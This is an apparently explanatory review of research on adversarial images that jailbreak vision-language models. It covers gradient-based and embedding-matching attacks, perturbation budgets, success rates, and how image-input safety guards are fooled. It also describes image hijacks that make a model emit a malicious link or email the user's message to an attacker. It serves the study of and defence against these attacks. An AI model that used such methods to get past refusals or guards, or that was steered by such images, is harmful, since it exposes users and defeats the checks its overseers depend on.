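# Adversarial images against vision-language models, and why text-based safety defences miss them

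## How a vision-language model reads an image, and where its safety checks sit

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about what is on a screen. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and companies that host them often add a separate classifier to catch those the model fails to refuse. An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a VLM misreads it or answers a request it would refuse if it were made in text.

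Researchers make these images in two main ways. In a pixel-space attack, they adjust the pixels to make the whole model more likely to give a chosen kind of output. In an embedding-space attack, they work only on the component that turns a picture into numbers. They adjust the pixels until those numbers match the ones for some other picture or phrase, then ask a harmless-looking question about the altered picture. Neither method has to put anything legible in the picture. Engineers built most safety checks for text, so whether they catch an attack depends on where the picture enters the model and which checks it passes on the way.

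### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA is a good example because its design is simple and many attack studies use it. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two networks that other groups had trained: the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna, an open language model.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a dog on a beach and asks what it shows. The computer represents the photo as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, works with images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder divides the photo into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, for each patch. A projection layer converts each embedding into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the length the language model uses for a token (a word or part of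 a word); *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives these sizes. The language model's lookup table converts the typed question into vectors of the same length. The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence and writes its answer.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, put this path in one line. With plain names for the inputs, it reads:

Y = f([W·I(image), T(text)])

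Here I is the vision encoder, and I(image) is the set of vectors it produces from the photo. W is the projection that converts those vectors to the length the language model takes as input. T turns the typed words into vectors of the same length. The square brackets join the two sets of vectors end to end in one sequence. f is the language model that processes this sequence, and Y is the text it outputs.

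The model never turns the picture into words during this process. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the similar design of Qwen2.5-VL, describes the patch vectors as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. But a typed token can only produce one of a fixed set of vectors, one per vocabulary entry, while a patch can produce a continuous range of them, including vectors that no typed text would produce. This is part of why images are easier to attack than text.

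Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages and left I unchanged in both. They first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned pictures, then trained W and f together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. Anyone who downloads the public CLIP encoder therefore has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that processes images, even without access to the rest of the model.

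Newer models keep the three parts but are more complicated. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which W is a two-layer network that merges each 2-by-2 block of image features into a single vector, and the number of vectors varies with the size of the photo. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, which the one-line formula leaves out. After a short stage that trained only W, the Qwen team trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, and then a trillion more. This changed the encoder, which began as the public network SigLIP-2, so an attacker who has only the public SigLIP-2 weights has a related encoder but not an exact copy. The difference hardly matters for Qwen3-VL, whose weights are also public, but it would matter for a closed model built the same way.

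### Where a check can sit

A safety check can be built into the language model, or it can examine the typed input, the typed input together with the image, or the answer. Some of these checks are text-side, meaning they work on text or were trained on it.

Refusal training changes f itself. Developers fine-tune the language model on examples and human preferences until it declines certain requests. In early VLMs, they did this before the model could process images. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) points out that builders usually attached an encoder to an off-the-shelf language model that had already learned to refuse, and did not align the combined model. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) places LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 in this group, and names Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL as models whose makers did some safety training after joining the parts. Refusal training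 is therefore a text-side check in LLaVA and a mixed one in later models. Whether refusals learned from text carry over to image vectors is an empirical question about the model's internal states.

A guard is a separate classifier that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it, and a guard on the text input is text-side in the most literal sense. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known one trained at Meta, a language model that classifies the user's message or the model's reply as safe or unsafe. When it screens the user's message, it receives only the typed words. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only guards by drawing harmful requests as words inside images, putting a harmless placeholder in the text field, and counting how often the guards flagged the input. The headline rate was exactly 0%, though one run with a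 guard named WildGuard had 9%. The title refers to the paper's diagnosis that the guards would catch these requests if they received them.

The obvious remedy is a guard that also takes the image as input. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, built one by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter VLM. On Meta's internal test set, it caught 62% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. One difficulty is that an image and a question can be ambiguous together. In the paper's example, someone asks how to buy "this" under a photo of several objects, and the right verdict depends on which object they mean. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes two newer guards of this kind: Llama Guard 4, which accepts text with or without images, and GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons in writing before giving a verdict.

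A guard that takes images is itself a VLM, with the same kind of front end as the model it protects, which an attacker can target. Chi and colleagues tested such an attack on 100 harmful conversations, with full knowledge of the guard. The guard passed 21% of the harmful prompts as safe before they altered the images. It passed 70% when they changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and 82% when they set no limit on the changes. They regard these as worst-case figures, and a real attacker would also have to get past the protected model with the same input.

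An output guard checks the model's reply. It works mostly on text, but it avoids the problem the other defences have, because a harmful reply is in plain words however strange the image was. The same Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 92% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged under 2% of harmless ones. Tampering with the image helped the attacker much less here, raising the share of harmful replies that the guard passed from 6% to 22% at the 8-step limit, and to 27% with no limit. Zhang and colleagues note that all their guards screened only inputs, and that an output monitor might catch what those missed. The claim that text-based defences miss adversarial images therefore applies to text-side checks on the input and to refusals learned from text, not to checks on the reply.

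### What "slightly altered" means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write the altered image as the original plus a perturbation η, and require that no element of η exceed a limit ε. This limit, called the perturbation budget, applies to each pixel value separately and does not restrict how many values change.

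If a red value in the dog photo is 120 and the budget is 16, the attacker may set it anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may fall to 234 but can only rise to 255, the maximum. Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so 120 becomes 0.471 and the budget becomes 16/255, or 0.063. Most attacks take many small steps, which together might raise the red value from 120 to 139, over the limit. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) deals with this by clipping after every step, which would return the value to 136. The budget is meant to keep changes too slight to notice, but it does not measure what people notice, and a change of 16 can be visible on a smooth patch of sky.

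Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes this small can matter by considering a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A 336-by-336 photo has 338,688 pixel values. Suppose that m is 0.001 and ε is 0.063. Changing one value then increases the sum by about 0.00006, and changing all of them increases it by about 21. Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a photo of a panda as a gibbon by altering the pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

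### What the attacker can get at

To work out which way to change each pixel, an attacker needs a gradient, which measures how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. The attacker's access to the model determines how much of it they can compute the gradient through.

With white-box access, the attacker knows I, W and f and can trace an effect from the answer back to the pixels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including adaptive attacks, where the attacker also knows the defences. With black-box access, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send queries and observe Y. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. The most important gray-box case for VLMs is encoder-only access, where the attacker has I, often because it is a public network, but knows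 nothing about f. Shayegani and colleagues use this kind of access. They accurately describe their access to the language side as black-box, but their attack still needs the encoder.

A black-box attacker can also prepare an image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and hope that it works on the target too. Published attacks on commercial models mostly depend on this kind of transfer. The term "black-box" is therefore loose, because the attacker has full knowledge of the surrogate, though not of the target.

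### Three aims and one statistic

Someone who tampers with the dog photo might want the model to give any wrong description, or a particular one such as "a red bus". They might instead want it to answer something it should have refused.

For image classifiers, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the formulas for a wrong label and for a chosen wrong label side by side. In both, L measures the model's error and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels:

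any wrong label: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, true label))

a chosen wrong label: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, chosen label))

The plus sign moves the image away from the correct output, and the minus sign moves it towards the output the attacker chose. The third aim, jailbreaking, has no counterpart in classifiers because they do not refuse requests. Gong and colleagues define a jailbreak as rewriting a prohibited query to make a useful answer more likely than if the user had asked directly.

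Papers report all three measures as "attack success rate" (ASR), but the numbers are not comparable. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports two of the three for the same attack. Against Claude-3.5, the attack produced a wrong description 67% of the time and the attacker's chosen wrong description 26% of the time. For an earlier method, M-Attack, the figures were 52% and 7%.

Even when the attacker's goal is the same, the reported success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, reports a 95% attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o when the goal is to make the model give a description the attacker chose. By a stricter measure, 54% of the images produced a description with at least half of the target's keywords, and 13% produced one with all of them. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an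 automatic judge scores how well the answer fits the attacker's target, and any score above a threshold counts as a success. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the attack's success rate from 97% to 28% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ren and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is confused or irrelevant. They instead count failures to follow the instruction separately. When they gave Llama 3.2 Vision harmful requests drawn as text in images, 12% of the replies were refusals of some kind, 84% failed to follow the instruction, and 4% were real successes. Counting every non-refusal as a success would give a success rate of 88%.

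### Which inputs contain words

The arguments for and against text-side checks depend on what a reader could understand from the input. For example, three customers might want the recipe for a restaurant's house sauce, which the restaurant's chat assistant must not give out.

| | Text jailbreak | Rendered-text attack | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer types | A story in which a chef recites the recipe | A neutral question about the picture | A neutral question about the picture |
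| What a person sees in the picture | There is no picture | The words "house sauce recipe" | A bowl of fruit |
| What a transcription tool recovers | The request, wrapped in a story | The subject of the request | Nothing about sauce |

A rendered-text attack draws the harmful request as readable words inside an image. It needs only black-box access because it involves no optimisation or perturbation. Gong and colleagues, whose FigStep is the standard example, report an average success rate of 82.5% on six open VLMs. They distinguish the attack from prompt injection, where text in an image competes with the user's instruction, whereas in FigStep the typed and drawn text work together.

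Not every VLM can transcribe rendered text, even when a person or a competent transcription tool can read it. When Ren and colleagues asked LLaVA to report the words in a FigStep image, it could not report them accurately, although it had picked up some of their meaning. A recovery defence, which turns the input into plain text before a guard model checks it, therefore needs a component that can transcribe rendered text accurately.

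The ability to read text in images does not help against a perturbed image, because the alteration does not spell anything. Zhang and colleagues exclude pixel-space and embedding-space attacks from their tests for this reason, describing them as "leaving no legible payload to invert". But a text-side check has nothing to find only when the typed question is harmless too. Ren and colleagues describe work by Qi and others in which one perturbed image, sent with an openly harmful written request, gets several models to comply. A text guard could block that request without seeing the image.

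## White-box experiments: images optimised against the whole model

To test whether an image can undo a model's refusals, researchers searched for such images with full access to open VLMs, whose weights anyone can download. The first results came in mid-2023, a few months after LLaVA was released, and later attacks mostly refine the same method.

### The objective

The attacker chooses a text that the model should not produce and searches for the perturbation that makes it most likely. Write x for the original image, η for the perturbation, q for the typed question and y for the target text. The attacker wants the η that minimises

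loss = −log p(y | x + η, q), with every element of η between −ε and ε

where p(y | x + η, q) is the probability that the model responds to the altered image and the question with y. A model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product with one factor per token. Take the restaurant assistant that must not give out the sauce recipe, and suppose the target is a reply that opens with the three tokens "Sure", a comma and "here". With the unaltered picture, the first token might have a probability of 0.01 and the next two 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.004, which gives a loss of 5.5. If the perturbation raises the first probability to 0.9 and leaves the others alone, the product becomes 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.0.

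Attackers often target only an opening like this, because a reply that starts with harmful text usually continues that way without further help from the attacker, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023).

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which repeats the "chosen wrong label" step from the last section many times and clips the image after each step to keep it within the budget. To make one image work for many questions or many targets, the attacker minimises the sum of the losses for all of them.

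### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. If the gradient shows that a slightly higher red value in one pixel would lower the loss, the attacker can raise that value by one step.

For text, the gradient can be computed only with respect to each token's vector. It gives a direction in which to move that vector, but a small move produces a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary. The attacker has to replace the whole token with another, whose vector may be far away, and the gradient predicts the effect of large changes poorly. Text attacks therefore use a discrete search. They typically use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, run the model on each candidate, keep the best one and repeat.

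A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. At a budget of 16/255, each value can take about 33 levels (up to 16 steps up or down, or no change), and a single gradient computation gives a direction in which to change every value. An attacker who instead adds a 20-token suffix to a typed request, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, has about 640,000 ways to change just one token, and has to run the model to be sure what any of them does.

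The total counts differ even more. There are 33^150,528 possible images, or about 10^228,579, and 32,000^20 possible suffixes, or about 10^90. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar comparison with no limit on how much the pixels can change: 10^362,507 images against 10^128 texts of 32 words.

These totals don't prove that images are easier to attack. Nobody could try even 10^90 suffixes one by one, and having more candidates doesn't make a working one easier to find. The totals also don't measure how many of the images work, and a huge number of them differ by only one step in a few pixels, which hardly changes the model's output. The attacker relies on the gradient instead, and only experiments can show how much it helps.

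### How large the advantage is

Carlini and colleagues tried both text and image attacks. For the text attacks, they used two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a target toxic phrase. ARCA was the stronger method and worked best when its tokens came after the user's question. In that position, it succeeded in 84% of attempts on GPT-2 and 61% on a chat version of LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. It succeeded in 8% of attempts on Vicuna, which was trained to avoid toxic output.

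Carlini and colleagues suspected that the text attacks did poorly against Vicuna because the attacks were weak, rather than because Vicuna's training had worked. To test this, they used brute force on GPT-2 to find short token sequences that made it produce a rare next token, so that every test case had a known solution. They then used ARCA and GBDA to search for any sequence with the same effect. ARCA found one 11% of the time and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they succeeded 31% and 10% of the time. A failed text attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

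The image attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 (another early open VLM, built on Vicuna). The conditions favoured the attacker, because the attacks started from random noise and had no meaningful limit on how much they could change the image. The definition of success was also generous. In the text experiments, it included a reply in which Vicuna swore and then explained that it was kidding.

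The image changes were small, and smallest for LLaVA. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average distortions it reports differ only by a factor of three to five.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break aligned models too, and within months a method called GCG provided support for this. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used GCG as the text baseline in experiments on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. On 100 harmful requests not used in the optimisation, the model made a reasonable effort to comply 82% of the time with the GCG suffix, 92% with an optimised image within 8/255 of an ordinary photo, and 4% with the unaltered photo.

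A ten-point gap on 100 hand-graded requests is not large, and the set-up may have favoured the image. Bailey and colleagues gave the text attack 32 tokens, reasoning that LLaVA converts an image into 32 tokens. That number looks too low, because at one vector per 14-by-14-pixel patch, even a 224-by-224 image produces 256 vectors. The image attack probably had eight times as many vectors as the text attack.

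The gap between image and text attacks was much wider when the attacker wanted exact wording. Bailey and colleagues tried to make the model reply to any request with one fixed sentence containing a link. This worked 99% of the time with an image at 8/255 and 13.5% with text. They counted only exact matches, though, and most replies to the text attack contained the right sentence followed by some wrong tokens.

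Qi and colleagues made the fairest of the three comparisons. They used MiniGPT-4, which reduces an image to 32 vectors, and optimised 32 text tokens on the same objective as their images. The text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the image attack with perturbations limited to 16/255.

The image and text attacks differed less in behaviour than in loss. On 1,225 prompts that invite a toxic continuation, the model produced toxic output 35% of the time with an ordinary image, 55% with the text attack, 54% with an adversarial image at 16/255, and 67% with one at 64/255. Qi and colleagues caution that nothing in theory guarantees images an advantage and that better text searches may close the gap.

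Images seem easier to attack than text, but by 2023 neither was safe on the open models these groups tested.

### One image, many requests

Carlini and colleagues optimised for one toxic phrase at a time, but Qi and colleagues found that a single image could change a model's replies to requests that weren't used to make it. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and altered a photo of a panda so that MiniGPT-4, given the image and no typed question, was more likely to produce them. Then they paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each, and read the replies to see which ones followed the instruction.

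| Input to MiniGPT-4 | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 26% | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| Image altered within 16/255 | 62% | 59% | 80% | 50% |
| Image with no limit on changes | 79% | 91% | 84% | 63% |
| Text attack | 59% | 69% | 24% | 27% |

Although the 66 sentences were insults, the image also made the model much more likely to comply with requests about violence and crime. MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak even without the attack. Given an ordinary picture, it complied with about half of the requests in two of the table's categories, and the attack at 16/255 raised compliance with disinformation requests by only ten percentage points. Oddly, the text attack made the model less likely to comply with requests about violence and crime.

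A better test of refusal training is the LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, whose language model had gone through instruction tuning and several rounds of training on human preferences. On the toxic-continuation prompts, LLaVA's rate of toxic output rose from 9% to 52% under the strongest of four white-box attacks. These rates measure toxic language, so they don't show how often the model would help with a dangerous task.

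Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, where developers keep a model's weights fixed and adjust only the vectors it receives as input. This can adapt a model to a new task about as well as retraining it. On this view, the 66 sentences work as examples of a general way of behaving, and the image makes the model behave that way. This is plausible, but their experiments measured only outputs and couldn't confirm it.

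Bailey and colleagues generalised the approach. They defined the desired behaviour as a rule that assigns a reply to every user message, then optimised one image to make the model follow that rule across a large set of messages. For the fixed-sentence attack, they optimised the image on tens of thousands of everyday instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. In a second attack, the image had to make the model copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker.

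| Budget | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |

All three attacks go from nearly useless to mostly successful as the perturbation limit rises from 2/255 to 4/255. The jailbreak then succeeds less often when there is no limit, even though a larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows. Bailey and colleagues think this is because they optimised for replies that open by agreeing to the request. With enough freedom, the image makes the model produce that opening without answering, so the loss keeps falling while fewer replies give the attacker what they asked for.

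They also tested an attacker who controls only part of the picture, such as one image on a web page that an assistant views as a screenshot. For the fixed sentence, a square covering 7% of the pixels worked 95% of the time if it stayed in one place. When its position varied, the square had to cover about half the picture to reach 98%.

Their fourth attack used an image in place of a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as if it were in Rome. They first tried to match the image's embedding to the instruction's. This failed because the model represents images and text in separate regions of its embedding space, a problem that is also relevant to the compositional attack.

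The researchers gave the model a written instruction, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token, and optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. They used probabilities because the instruction doesn't change the wording of most answers. For example, if the instruction says the Eiffel Tower is somewhere else, the model still names the same capital of the United States, but the probabilities shift slightly.

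With no limit on the changes to the image, 85% of the answers to 20 test questions were consistent with the move to Rome. For example, when asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. When the changes were limited to 16/255, the rate was 10%. The paper's abstract claims over 80% for all four attacks and describes the perturbations as small, but this attack never exceeded 80% with small perturbations.

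### What a text guard would receive

Qi and colleagues typed their harmful requests in plain words, which a text guard could block. They note that moderation tools could filter both the harmful instructions and the harmful outputs, but that these tools have limited accuracy and often disagree with each other. The jailbreak by Bailey and colleagues also uses a typed harmful request.

In these jailbreaks, the altered picture gets the language model to comply with text requests that it would usually refuse alongside an ordinary picture. This is strong evidence that a model's own refusal training on text doesn't reliably hold once image vectors are part of the input. The experiments provide no evidence that text guards fail, because none of them put a guard in front of the model.

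In the fixed-sentence and leaked-message attacks, by contrast, the user types something ordinary, and the image alone makes the model send them to a malicious website or email their message to a stranger. A guard on the typed input has nothing harmful to detect. An output guard may not help much either, since guards for harmful content aren't trained to catch a friendly sentence with a link in it. Bailey and colleagues didn't test this.

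Whether the perturbation budget needs to be small depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who attacks the model directly, from a malicious third party, who gets an honest user to pass on bad data. A user who wants to jailbreak a model can upload an image with visible noise, but a third party needs one that looks normal to the person who opens it.

### Later attacks and a newer model

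Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, replaced the fixed budget with a penalty. Their attack minimises

loss = (mean squared change in pixel value) + c · (average loss on the harmful target sentences)

where c sets how much visible change the attacker will accept in return for a stronger effect. No single pixel has a hard limit, so the search can make large changes where they help most and leave the rest of the picture nearly alone.

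Like Qi and colleagues, they used a set of 66 derogatory sentences, along with prompts that invite toxic continuations. The share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute rose from 34% with a clean image to 69% on BLIP-2, and from 28% to 66% on MiniGPT-4. For comparison, they also ran attacks with a fixed budget, the best of which reached 64% on BLIP-2 and 57% on MiniGPT-4.

Mia and Amini's own measurements don't support their description of the images as imperceptible. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the JaiLIP image scored 0.47 and the 16/255 image 0.60. On a second measure, based on how neural networks represent images, the JaiLIP image was almost as far from the original as the 32/255 image was. Part of JaiLIP's advantage over the 16/255 attack may therefore come from changing the picture more.

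They also ran a test with 150 questions about transport, using an image they had optimised on 130 replies from that field. GPT-5 judged 30% of BLIP-2's answers harmful with a clean image and 75% with the optimised one. In the one example they print, BLIP-2 with the clean image was asked how to get away with a traffic offence and just repeated the question. That counts as safe but isn't a refusal, so some of the measured increase may come from BLIP-2 starting to answer questions it had previously failed to answer.

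JaiLIP was a new attack on models from 2023, so its results can't show whether newer models resist attacks better. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in 2024. Using full access to the weights, they altered photos to make the models answer 500 ordinary questions wrongly. They didn't try to jailbreak either model. The table below shows the share of correct answers lost, calculated from the accuracies they report.

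| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Correct answers lost | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 8% | 32.4% | 24% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% (from a clean score of 41.6%) |

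There are good reasons to doubt Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA. They base it on accuracy, which fell by at most about 10 points for Llama and by 36 for LLaVA. But Llama was already getting most questions wrong on clean images, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. At budgets up to 16/255, where the changes are hard to see, it lost a larger share of them than LLaVA did. Llama's clean score was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they set up the model, perhaps the prompt format or the image processing.

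The attack also looks weak. Llama's accuracy rises from 32% to 37% as the budget grows from 4/255 to 128/255. Every image within 4/255 is also within 128/255, so a thorough search at the larger budget should do at least as much damage. Sampling error of three or four points could explain some of the rise. But Fox and colleagues ran at most a few dozen optimisation steps per image, while Qi and colleagues ran thousands. Even at 255/255, where the attacker could replace the entire picture, LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly, though some of them could probably be guessed without the picture.

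The attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision described in the last section is better evidence about this generation of models. Meta built that guard on Llama 3.2 Vision, and slight changes to the images made it classify most harmful prompts as safe. The guard is a classifier, so this isn't a direct measurement of refusals either, but it makes it unlikely that Llama 3.2 Vision's image input is robust.

This evidence doesn't suggest that newer open models resist white-box attacks better. But it is thin, and the newest model it covers is from 2024. It doesn't establish how well such attacks would work on models like Qwen3-VL, whose developers trained the encoder and language model together on far more data.

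### From a weakness to a usable attack

A successful white-box attack finds an image within the budget on which the model fails, which proves that the model's refusals don't hold for every image within that budget. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed an image that exists. The text searches by Carlini and colleagues missed working text inputs even when the researchers knew there was one to find.

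A white-box result doesn't show that an outsider could carry out the attack. The search needs gradients through the whole model, which a company that keeps its weights private doesn't provide. The outsider would have to optimise the image on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. When Bailey and colleagues moved their fixed-sentence images between LLaVA and BLIP-2, the success rate was 0% in both directions.

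Qi and colleagues point out that many companies build their products on open models, whose weights every attacker already has. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer also has full access and faces no guard, but they hardly need an adversarial image because they could fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If a company keeps its language model private but uses a public vision encoder, an outsider can still compute a gradient through the encoder.

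## Encoder-only experiments: a harmless question and an image that carries the subject

Shayegani and colleagues built an attack that uses only that gradient. It splits a forbidden request in two. The attacker types a vague question and puts its subject into an ordinary-looking picture.

The restaurant assistant from the earlier example refuses to give out the house sauce recipe. The customer now asks "How do I make this?" and attaches a photo of a bowl of fruit. The customer has altered the photo's pixels so that the vision encoder returns almost the same vectors as it would for a photo of the sauce bottle. If the attack works, the assistant answers as though the photo showed the bottle.

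### Matching an embedding

A white-box attacker picks a piece of text and looks for an image that makes the model likely to write it. Here the attacker picks a second picture instead. Write x* for this target picture (the sauce bottle) and x′ for the altered one (the fruit). The attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

distance = ‖I(x*) − I(x′)‖₂

where I is the vision encoder and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance. To compute it, subtract one embedding from the other number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, (0.2, 0.9) for the fruit and (0.8, 0.1) for the bottle. The distance would be √(0.36 + 0.64), which is 1. If the attacker's changes to the pixels move the fruit photo's embedding to (0.78, 0.12), the distance falls to about 0.03. The attacker follows the gradient until the two embeddings nearly coincide.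 Shayegani and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per image on a modest GPU.

The attacker doesn't need the language model because the picture affects the answer only through I(image) in the formula from the first section, Y = f([W·I(image), T(text)]). If I(x′) equals I(x*), f receives the same input for both pictures, whatever W and f are. In practice the two vectors are only close, so the attacker also relies on f producing nearly the same output for nearly identical vectors.

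The same formula limits the attack, because even with a perfect match, the altered fruit photo only does what an undisguised photo of the bottle would do. If the assistant would refuse to explain how to make the sauce when a customer sends a photo of the bottle, it will also refuse when the customer sends the altered photo. The attack therefore works only if the model fails to refuse when a picture carries the subject, and the encoder gives two very different-looking pictures the same embedding.

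Shayegani and colleagues describe their images as benign-looking, and their objective allows a limit on how much the image changes. But their published algorithm doesn't enforce a limit, because it has no clipping step. It can also start from random noise or a white background instead of a photo. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable with white-box results at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 16/255.

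### Which targets worked

Shayegani and colleagues, who published the experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, tested LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, another early open VLM. They took eight scenarios from OpenAI's list of prohibited content, including hate, violence and self-harm. For each scenario they made eight images and wrote two vague questions. They sent every pairing to both models 25 times, for a total of 6,400 queries, and three annotators judged the replies.

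The experiments also compared four kinds of target that the attacker can match the image to. One is text that names the subject, and CLIP's text encoder converts this text into a vector. The other three are pictures of the subject's name in writing, of the subject itself, and of both together.

| What the image's embedding had to match | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text naming the subject | 0.7% | 0.6% |
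| Picture of the written name | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of the subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

With the combined target, success on LLaVA ranged from 74% for self-harm to 98% for hate.

The advantage of the combined target is too small to mean much. If Shayegani and colleagues divided the images evenly, each row covers only 16 images, two per scenario. Sending the same image 25 times shows how reliably that image works, but gives little evidence of how well another would work. The toxicity scores differ more clearly between targets. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave LLaMA-Adapter V2's replies an average score of 33 when the target was a written name, 36 when it was a picture of the subject, and 47 when it was both, compared with 2 for text targets.

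Text targets fail even though CLIP's training brings pictures and their captions together. Picture and text vectors still lie apart, and this modality gap is the obstacle that Bailey and colleagues ran into. Shayegani and colleagues speculate that an image optimised towards a text vector ends up far from the vectors of real pictures, so the language model receives input unlike any image it was trained on.

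An earlier experiment supports this. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, also matched embeddings, but to make models misdescribe pictures rather than to jailbreak them. They picked random captions from a public dataset as target descriptions, generated a picture of each with an image generator, and used CLIP to score how closely various images matched the descriptions. On one version of CLIP, the generated pictures scored 0.31, images optimised to match those pictures scored 0.30, and images optimised to match the text directly scored 0.57. The text-optimised images scored much higher than pictures that actually showed what the text described, which suggests that they were unlike any normal picture.

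When Zhao and colleagues gave the images to six VLMs, those optimised towards text had less effect on all six than those optimised towards a picture. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the images exploit quirks of the encoder used to make them. Text targets still had an effect on UniDiffuser, where the similarity between the model's description and the target rose from 0.40 with a clean image to 0.66 with a text target and 0.70 with a picture target.

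Text targets may have failed on LLaVA for a different reason. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) explains that CLIP compares a picture with a caption using a single summary vector for the whole picture. LLaVA's language model works from the separate vectors for each patch. An attacker could therefore make the summary vector match the text while the patch vectors carry little trace of the subject. The results from Shayegani and colleagues fit both this explanation and their own.

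### How strong the evidence is

The text-target row uses the same questions with images that didn't work. When someone asks how to make "this" about a picture with no recognisable subject, the model has nothing harmful to explain. The row therefore shows that the picture has to carry the subject, but it isn't a control for whether the model would otherwise have refused.

The results table lacks two other useful comparisons. The success rate with undisguised target pictures would show how much the attack loses by hiding the subject. The success rate when the same requests are typed out in full would show how much refusal training the attack gets past. The second is especially important because this version of LLaVA used Vicuna, whose refusals were already weak in Qi and colleagues' tests of MiniGPT-4.

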